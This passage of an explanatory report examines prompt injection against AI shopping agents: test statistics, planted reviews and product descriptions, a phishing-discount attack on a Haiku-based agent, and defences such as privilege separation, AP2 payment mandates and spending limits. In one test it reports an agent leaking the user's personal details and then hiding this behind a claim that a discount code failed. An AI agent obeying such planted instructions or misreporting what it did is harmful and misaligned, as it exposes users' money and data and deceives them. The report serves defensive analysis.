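The two models' rates differed by an average of 32 points per template across the 13 templates, although their overall rates differed by less than one point. Each model's rate on a template comes from 36 runs. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of less than 10 points, so most of the difference is real. Gemini's rate understated the other model's on eight templates and overstated it on the other five.

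The two reviews that asked for extra orders had the same purpose, but the weaker model overstated GPT-5's risk on one and understated it on the other. A tester therefore couldn't correct the results by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. Finding the right correction for each review would require testing GPT-5 on it, which would make the weaker model's result unnecessary.

### When the cheap model is the right one to test

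If a product runs on a cheap model, it has that model's weaknesses, and a test on a flagship model would be misleading. Laura Kankaala, who heads threat intelligence at the security company F-Secure, gives this reason in *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?* for testing an agent built on Claude Haiku. She expects developers to choose cheaper models to cut costs and to rely on standing instructions to make up for weaker security.

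She built the agent and a mock marketplace with many sellers. The agent's memory held the user's name, address, card details, date of birth and part of a Social Security number. She asked the agent to find a cheap, well-reviewed spring coat and to do everything automatically. A review on one product mentioned a 30% discount code on another website, which was a phishing page that asked for the user's personal details.

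In 12 of 100 runs, the agent opened the phishing page and submitted the details. In the other 88, it ignored the offer or invented a discount code. It almost never told the user that it had shared anything, and typically reported only that the code couldn't be found or didn't work.

With 100 runs, the true rate for this set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. The rate might be higher among agents that read the review, since some runs stopped partway through the purchase. Textbook commands to ignore previous instructions mostly failed on the same agent, which fits the evidence from StakeBench that payloads work best when they resemble the user's task. An agent asked to find the best deal already has a reason to look for a discount.

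The experiment doesn't show that Haiku's price tier caused the leaks. Kankaala didn't run a more expensive model for comparison, and she deliberately gave the agent vague standing instructions. She also doesn't say which version of Haiku she used. A more expensive model might not have protected the shopper. Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0% in Rashidi's office tasks, and it did slightly better than the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards.

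### Which models shopping products use

The few known cases neither confirm nor refute Kankaala's forecast about cheap models. Google's free agent runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, while OpenAI's "dots" run on the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so at least one paying agent doesn't use a cheap tier.

Even when a product's main model is known, it may be unclear whether the product sends some of its work to another model. A developer might give easy errands to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Suppose the cheap model handles 80% of errands with an ASR of 12%, and the expensive one handles the rest with an ASR of 2%. The product's ASR is then 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%, but a test of the expensive model alone would put it at 2%.

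A product could also use two models for one errand, with a cheap model summarising the reviews and an expensive model making the decision. If the cheap model copies a planted instruction into its summary, the expensive model receives that instruction from the product's own software instead of from a stranger's review. Testing each model separately would miss this route, so the tester has to attack the whole product.

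### What a cheaper model has to save

Choosing a cheaper model can make financial sense even if it is easier to attack. Suppose it saves $0.05 per shopping task but has an ASR 10 percentage points higher, and a successful attack costs $50. If a share *q* of tasks meet an attack, the extra expected loss per task is

*q* × 0.10 × $50 = $5*q*.

This equals the saving of $0.05 when *q* is 1%, so the cheaper model costs less overall only if fewer than one task in 100 is attacked. In general, the break-even share of attacked tasks is the saving divided by the product of the extra ASR and the loss.

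Here, an agent "meets an attack" when it reads the payload, so the attack success rate (ASR) must come only from runs in which the agent read it. A developer who instead counts every task with a payload somewhere on the site should use the ASR across all of those tasks. Mixing the two methods would either count the agent's failure to reach the payload twice or leave it out.

The answer is sensitive to the figures used. The second and third rows below use the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's browser test and keep the invented saving of $0.05.

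| Extra ASR of the cheaper model | Loss per successful attack | Break-even share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | $50 | 1% |
| 4 points (Haiku and Opus without safeguards) | $50 | 2.5% |
| 1 point (Haiku and Opus with improved safeguards) | $50 | 10% |
| 10 points | $500 | 0.1% |

Nobody can yet estimate *q* with confidence. Google's search of the public web found pages with planted instructions, but it didn't measure how many shopping trips pass through those pages. The share could also rise once an attack becomes profitable, because sellers and criminals will plant more instructions.

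Ordinary mistakes can matter as much as attacks. If the cheaper model makes one more bad $50 purchase per 1,000 tasks on clean pages, the extra mistakes cost an average of $0.05 per task, which cancels the saving from using that model even without any attacks.

The calculation also treats the developer and the shopper as one party. The developer usually pays for the model, while the shopper pays for the wrong charger unless someone refunds it. A developer can therefore save money by choosing a cheaper model even when users lose more than the developer saves.

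### What zero successes in 100 trials can rule out

Suppose a tester attacks an agent 100 times and never succeeds. If the true ASR is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At *p* = 3%, that chance is just under 5%. The tester can therefore rule out an ASR above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not one of 1% or 2%. If the agent faced the same attack on 10,000 shopping trips, an ASR of 2% would mean about 200 successes.

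A handy approximation for other sample sizes is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a success | Highest ASR that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row applies to GPT-5's zeros for individual StakeBench reviews, such as the one that asked for personal details. The true rate behind each of those zeros could still be as high as about 8%.

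Only trials in which the agent read the payload should count as evidence about whether it obeys. If no attack succeeds in 100 trials, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3%. If the agent never reached the payload in 40 of those trials, the limit rises to about 5%. Repeating a payload also gives the tester less information than trying a new one. If a tester runs ten scenarios ten times each, and all ten runs of a scenario always end alike, the tester has only ten independent results. Even if no attack succeeds, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could then be as high as 26%.

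Comparing two models takes more trials than testing one. A tester needs roughly 600 independent trials on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between attack success rates of 2% and 5%. Many published comparisons between tiers use far fewer trials.

These calculations cover only the attacks that the tester tried. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers who adapted the appearance of web pages to their target agents compromised them more than 90% of the time on average. The successful pages also worked on other agents.

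### What a sound test must report

A useful report has to describe the whole agent: the model and its exact version, the reasoning effort, the framework, the standing instructions and any safeguards. It should also state what the user asked for and whether the agent could pay without approval. If the test used a stand-in for the deployed model, the report should say so and give results for both models on at least some of the same attacks.

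The report must also state which model the attacker's payloads came from, whether the attacker could revise them after a failure, and how many attempts each scenario allowed. A fixed list of payloads is good for checking whether an update has made an agent worse, but testers need an adaptive attack on the agent itself to support a claim that it is hard to hijack.

For each kind of harm, the tester should publish how many runs got through each stage, rather than a single ASR. Here is an invented result for one product-switching attack.

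| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Pages with a payload | 500 |
| Agent read the payload | 410 |
| Agent began to follow it | 61 |
| Agent paid for the attacker's product | 38 |
| Agent hit the time or step limit | 25 |
| Agent bought the same product on 500 clean pages | 3 |

According to these counts, the agent reached the payload in 82% of runs, obeyed it in 15% of those and finished in 62% of the runs in which it obeyed. The ASR is 7.6%, or about 7% after subtracting the purchases that the agent would probably have made anyway. The 25 runs that hit a limit are counted separately, so readers won't mistake them for resistance. The report should also state how many different scenarios the 500 runs covered, since 500 runs of one scenario would be weak evidence about others.

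Testing the deployed agent can be inexpensive. Wang and colleagues spent about $850 on model use for all of StakeBench, including failed runs, clean runs and the automated judge. That is less than 27 cents for each of the 3,168 attacked runs. If a newer flagship model cost ten times as much, a test of the same size would cost about $8,500.

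## Which protections work whatever the model?

A protection works regardless of the model if ordinary software enforces it, as with a spending limit or a rule that keeps review text away from the model that places the order. Such protections can cap a shopper's loss, and some block certain attacks completely. But software that checks an order against fixed rules can't tell whether the agent picked the right product, so an attacker whose product satisfies the rules can still make the sale.

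### Preventing obedience and limiting its effects

Some protections, including the training, standing instructions and text-scanning detectors described earlier, make the model less likely to obey a payload without restricting what the agent can do. Their strength varies between models because they depend on how a model reacts to the attacker's wording, and attackers who keep revising their text have broken many of them.

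Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, and an agent reads 50 passages on a shopping trip. If the errors are independent, the detector will flag at least one harmless passage on about 39% of trips without an attack (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Removing one review does little harm, but removing a product's description could make the agent miss the best product.

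Other protections limit what the model can do next if it obeys an injected instruction. For example, a wallet may block payments to unknown shops or payments above the user's limit. This software checks the order against a rule and ignores the wording of the page, so a more persuasive payload doesn't help the attacker. These restrictions also make the agent less useful, because they block some purchases the user would have wanted.

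### Keeping reviews away from the model that buys

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the model that chooses the agent's actions never reads a review. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison in 2023, in which a privileged model chooses actions and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't act. The quarantined model's answers go to the user, and the privileged model never receives them. An agent built this way can safely summarise emails, but it can't choose between two chargers based on their reviews.

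Type-directed privilege separation lets the quarantined model return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence written by the attacker, so none can carry an instruction. The developer also limits how many values the model can return at once, because a long series of numbers could encode a message.

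The researchers' shopping agent handles a product page as follows.

1. The software gives each review to the quarantined model.
2. For each review, the quarantined model returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10. One rates how strongly the review supports the product, and the other rates how relevant the review is.
3. The agent takes the median of each set of scores and counts the reviews.
4. The privileged model receives the two medians, the count and the rest of the product page. It then buys the product or keeps looking.

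This should also stop a forged button in a review, because the model that clicks never sees the text that imitates one.

### The WebShop experiment

Jacob and colleagues tested the design in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products copied from real listings. They ran the agent with GPT-4o on 500 shopping requests, five times each. WebShop has no reviews, so they had GPT-4o write some.

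Each request was based on a particular product, which the agent had to find. In the attacked runs, one of that product's reviews ended with a false legal warning with an instruction to leave the page and buy something else. The attack success rate (ASR) covers only requests where the agent chose the right product in at least three of five clean runs. An attack succeeded if, in at least three of five attacked runs, the agent visited the right page and then chose a different product.

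The table also shows two other agents that the researchers built, one for arranging meetings by email and one for fixing software bugs.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | ASR, undefended | ASR, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o (2024) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Meetings | GPT-4o (2024) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 (2025) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

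With the defence, the shopping agent succeeded on only three more requests out of 500, a difference well within chance, so the defence did not measurably reduce task success. But the agent hardly needed reviews in WebShop, because WebShop scores a purchase by the product's features and price, and the researchers added the reviews afterwards. A real review might say that a charger works with one laptop and overheats with another, and two scores would lose that detail. The agent also failed nearly four in five requests with or without the defence.

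The bug-fixing agent is a better example of how much performance drops when the details of the text matter. It fixed 81 of 180 bugs when it had to work from a list of suspicious places in the code, compared with 123 when it had a written bug report.

The defended agents' zero attack success rates are stronger evidence than a zero from a model that happened to resist, because they follow from the agents' design. The attacked runs only confirmed that the software worked as intended. Replacing GPT-4o with a weaker or stronger model shouldn't change these results.

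But the guarantee covers only the text that goes through the quarantined model, which in the shopping agent is the reviews. The seller's title and description still reach the privileged model, so a dishonest seller could plant an instruction in them. A developer could close this gap by having the quarantined model turn the listing into fixed fields, such as price, wattage and number of ports. But every kind of product needs its own fields, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find suitable ones for bug reports. The agent also has to run at least two models, which adds cost and delay.

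### Can a false number still mislead the buyer?

A review can still make the quarantined model return a false score, but using the median limits the damage. Suppose a charger has seven honest reviews, with support scores of 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7 and 7, and a rival adds a review with a payload that produces a score of 0. The median stays at 8, whereas the average would fall from 8 to 7. To lower the median to 0, the rival would need eight such reviews, one more than the number of honest ones.

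A product with few reviews has much less protection. With one honest review that scores 8, a single false 0 brings the median down to 4. The agent sees the number of reviews, so it can give less weight to a score based on only two. The protection also requires the quarantined model to read each review separately, since a payload in a batch could alter every score in that batch.

A badly chosen field could undo the defence. Suppose a developer asks the quarantined model for the number of the best product on the results page. The answer can only be a whole number, but a payload could change it to the number of the rival's charger, which the privileged model would then buy. The restricted types keep instructions from reaching the privileged model, but the developer still has to ensure that no single field decides the purchase.

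False facts also get through. If a seller advertises a 45-watt charger as a 65-watt one, even an uncompromised quarantined model will report 65 watts. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception, which they treat as a separate problem from prompt injection.

### How a payment mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, protects the last part of the purchase. It relies on payment mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. Each signature shows who approved the record, and it stops matching if anyone changes the record.

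The current version uses two mandates. The shop uses a checkout mandate to see what the agent may buy, and the payment companies use a payment mandate to see how much it may pay, to whom and by what method. Either can be open, meaning it sets conditions for a future order, or closed, meaning it covers one final order. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase made while the user is absent works roughly like this.

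1. The user asks for a charger. The agent drafts the conditions, such as the acceptable products, the shops and a maximum price.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, called the trusted surface, shows the user these conditions. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both name the agent's cryptographic key, so nobody else can use them.
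3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed statement of the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this order. They contain a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's statement, which would no longer match if anyone altered the order.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and issues a token for this payment. The agent never needs the card number.
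6. The shop checks the order against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order. Both then issue signed receipts.

If the user is present, the trusted surface shows the finished order and the user approves it directly, so open mandates aren't needed. Whether or not the user is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to carry out the checks, even at companies that use language models for other work.

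In the earlier charger example, the shop must refuse to sell the rival's 45-watt charger at $39 if the mandate lists only the $24 charger, but can sell it if the mandate specifies only the shop and a $40 limit.

The standard conditions in version 0.2 cover products, shops, price, total budget, repeat purchases, payment methods and dates. They don't cover features such as wattage, so a developer has to turn "at least 65 watts" into a list of products or define a new condition. The agent drafts that list, and may include the rival's charger if it has already read the planted review. The mandate identifies each product only by a code and a title, so a user who doesn't see the wattage in the title could easily approve the wrong charger.

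The standard conditions don't include the delivery address either. A planted review could therefore make the agent send the right charger to the wrong house without violating any of them, unless the shop or the agent's developer adds a check.

Protection against repeated orders depends on how developers build the agent. Version 0.2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until it has received proof that the previous attempt failed. Payment companies may reject duplicates, but they don't have to. If the language model can sign orders freely, a payload could make it sign several. The documentation therefore suggests having ordinary code check each order before signing it.

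### A ranking attack that left the signatures intact

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, attacked an AP2 shopping agent they had built with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. A dishonest seller had hidden an instruction in a product's description to rank that product first.

The agent ranked the seller's product first in all ten attacked trials and in none of the ten clean ones. In six of the attacked trials, that ranking clearly went against what the user wanted, such as a particular brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the instruction's influence was less obvious.

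The cryptography remained intact throughout because the attack took effect before anyone signed anything. The signatures prove that an order hasn't changed since its approval, but they can't show why the agent proposed those shoes. The defence from WebShop, as Jacob and colleagues tested it, wouldn't have helped here because it filters reviews and this payload was in a product description.

The experiment measured rankings, not completed purchases, and the user still had to approve the basket. Ten successes out of ten suggest a true rate above about 74% for this agent and this task, but they don't show how more expensive models would perform. The same Gemini model resisted most of the manipulation in Microsoft's simulated restaurant market. A badly chosen order from any model would pass AP2's signature checks, but how often an attacker can produce one depends on the model.

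In a separate direct attack, the researchers posed as a malicious user and tried to obtain other people's details. The agent exposed another user's data in two of ten trials. In one failure, it accepted a false identity claim without rechecking it. The weakness was that a language model decided who could see which data. Version 0.2 makes the holder of the payment details responsible for checking that an agent may use them, and ordinary code has to make that check.

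### What has changed in the protocol since

In a study published in January 2026, Debi and colleagues tested an older AP2 design with three mandates, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. The first version of AP2 covered purchases with the user present. Google has since released version 0.2, which replaces the three mandates with the checkout and payment mandates and allows purchases while the user is away. It has also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

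Version 0.2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A seller can still manipulate the ranking, but the agent can choose badly only within the user's conditions.

Those conditions determine whether shoppers are safer as a result. A mandate that names one charger may protect a user better than a hurried look at a basket. If the mandate sets only a budget, the attack Debi and colleagues demonstrated could go straight from ranking to payment, because no user sees the basket.

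Mandates also help only if the agent, the shop and the payment companies all support them. An agent that fills in an ordinary checkout page gets none of these checks. In Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), participants questioned whether competing standards will converge, work together, or fragment and stall adoption. In September, EMVCo (2026), the technical body for card-payment standards, published a draft framework of its own for agents' card payments.

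### What limits, seller lists and confirmation stop

Shoppers can get simpler protections without a new protocol. The table shows how three of them deal with attacks described earlier.

| What the attack does | Spending limit | Approved-seller list | User confirms each purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to a rival product in the same shop | Misses it if the price fits | Misses it | Stops it if the user notices |
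| Places the same order several times | Stops it if the limit covers the total | Misses it | Stops it if the user notices |
| Pays a fake shop | Caps the loss | Stops it | Stops it if the user recognises the fake |
| Changes the delivery address | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it if the screen shows the address |
| Gives away personal details | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, because there is no purchase to confirm |

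A spending limit is easy to enforce, but a limit per purchase is much weaker than a limit on the total. Three orders at $39 each stay under a limit of $40 per purchase but cost the user $117. A total budget of $40 would stop the second order. AP2 mandates can contain both kinds of limit.

Spending limits protect the shopper more than they discourage the attacker. A malicious site's request for a few dollars falls below almost any useful limit, and 10,000 payments of $3 would still bring in $30,000. A limit also has to be higher than the price of whatever the user wants, so someone who sends an agent to buy a laptop must set a high limit, which exposes more money.

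An approved-seller list stops payments to an unfamiliar fake shop. It doesn't help inside an approved shop, where strangers can still write reviews. If the user approves a large marketplace, the list may let in every seller there. The user also loses access to unfamiliar shops with better prices, which are one reason to use an agent. A list that governs only payments still lets the agent visit other sites, so it wouldn't have stopped the Haiku agent in Kankaala's test from typing personal details into a phishing page.

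Of the three protections, only confirmation can catch a wrong product at an acceptable price from an approved shop, and only if the user sees accurate details of the order. An attacker who controls the agent can make any summary it writes misleading, so ordinary software should build the confirmation screen from the shop's own record of the order. A bare request to approve a click, like the one Claude in Chrome showed during the forged-button attack, gives the user no order details to check.

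A better screen would show the product, seller, quantity, total price and delivery address beside the original request. In the charger example, the shopper would see "45 watts" next to "at least 65 watts". But shoppers who approve many correct orders may stop reading the screen, and it wouldn't show that the agent had passed over a cheaper charger.

If the user has to confirm every purchase, the agent also can't buy anything while they are asleep or busy. AP2 allows a compromise in which the agent completes orders that meet narrow conditions and asks the user about the rest. If a shop can't tell whether an order meets those conditions, it can return an error that sends the decision back to the user.

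The protections work best together because each leaves different risks. Suppose the software allows one order from one approved shop for any of three named chargers, with a $40 total budget and a fixed address. A planted review could still influence which charger the agent buys, but the user has already accepted all three. Personal details would remain at risk unless the agent also had no access to them or couldn't send them to other sites.

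ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* similarly recommends that shoppers approve every purchase, set firm limits and check the seller independently. If a service doesn't offer these controls, the shopper can use it for research and pay in person at the checkout.

### Who pays when a purchase goes wrong

When an agent makes an unwanted purchase within the user's limits, the shopper usually bears the loss first, and then has to return the product or persuade someone to refund it. Six banks warned about this on 22 September 2026: ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. Their joint report, quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), describes an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and disputes that leave out some of the companies involved.

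The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, be more open about how agents make decisions and protect customers' data, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. Disclosure would make it easier to trace an order to an agent, but it wouldn't settle who has to pay for a bad order. The banks have a stake in this because customers who dispute a card payment often turn to them first.

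American Express has offered protection for errors by agents, which moves some of the risk from the shopper to the card company. Whether it covers an attack depends on what counts as an error. If an agent obeys a planted review, the shopper would consider the purchase a mistake, but the order may look normal to the card company.

Disputes over card payments often depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. A thief with a stolen card clearly had no permission, but the answer is less clear when an agent with permission to buy a charger buys the wrong one. The shopper can reasonably argue that the permission covered only chargers of at least 65 watts. The shop can reasonably reply that it received a valid order from an agent the shopper had chosen, and that it delivered exactly what it sold.

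A signed mandate would settle some of these cases. If an order broke the user's conditions, the records would show that the shop or a payment company should have refused it. If the order met the conditions, the same records would support the shop's side of the dispute. A $39 charger bought under a mandate whose only condition was a $40 limit would look properly authorised, even if a planted review had caused the purchase. The mandates and receipts record what the user approved and what the shop sold, but not what the agent read in between. AP2's designers also leave the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

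In Britain, The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability for agents' purchases as unresolved. It surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers and found that far more were paying attention to the issue than felt they had the standards or guidance to act. The association looks to the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review for answers. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), on the Bank of England's staff blog, raises the related problem of how to apply payment law's fixed requirements to AI systems that may act differently each time. EMVCo's draft addresses how to establish that a consumer gave an agent authority to buy, but it is a consultation document and doesn't yet bind anyone.

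Whether developers have to refund bad purchases will also affect how secure they make their agents, because better protection may save them more in refunds than it costs.

For now, a shopper's best evidence is a record of the instructions, spending limits and approvals they gave the agent. ConsumerAffairs recommends keeping this record along with the receipts. It also repeats the US Federal Trade Commission's advice to pay by credit card, because credit cards offer protections when a purchase goes wrong.
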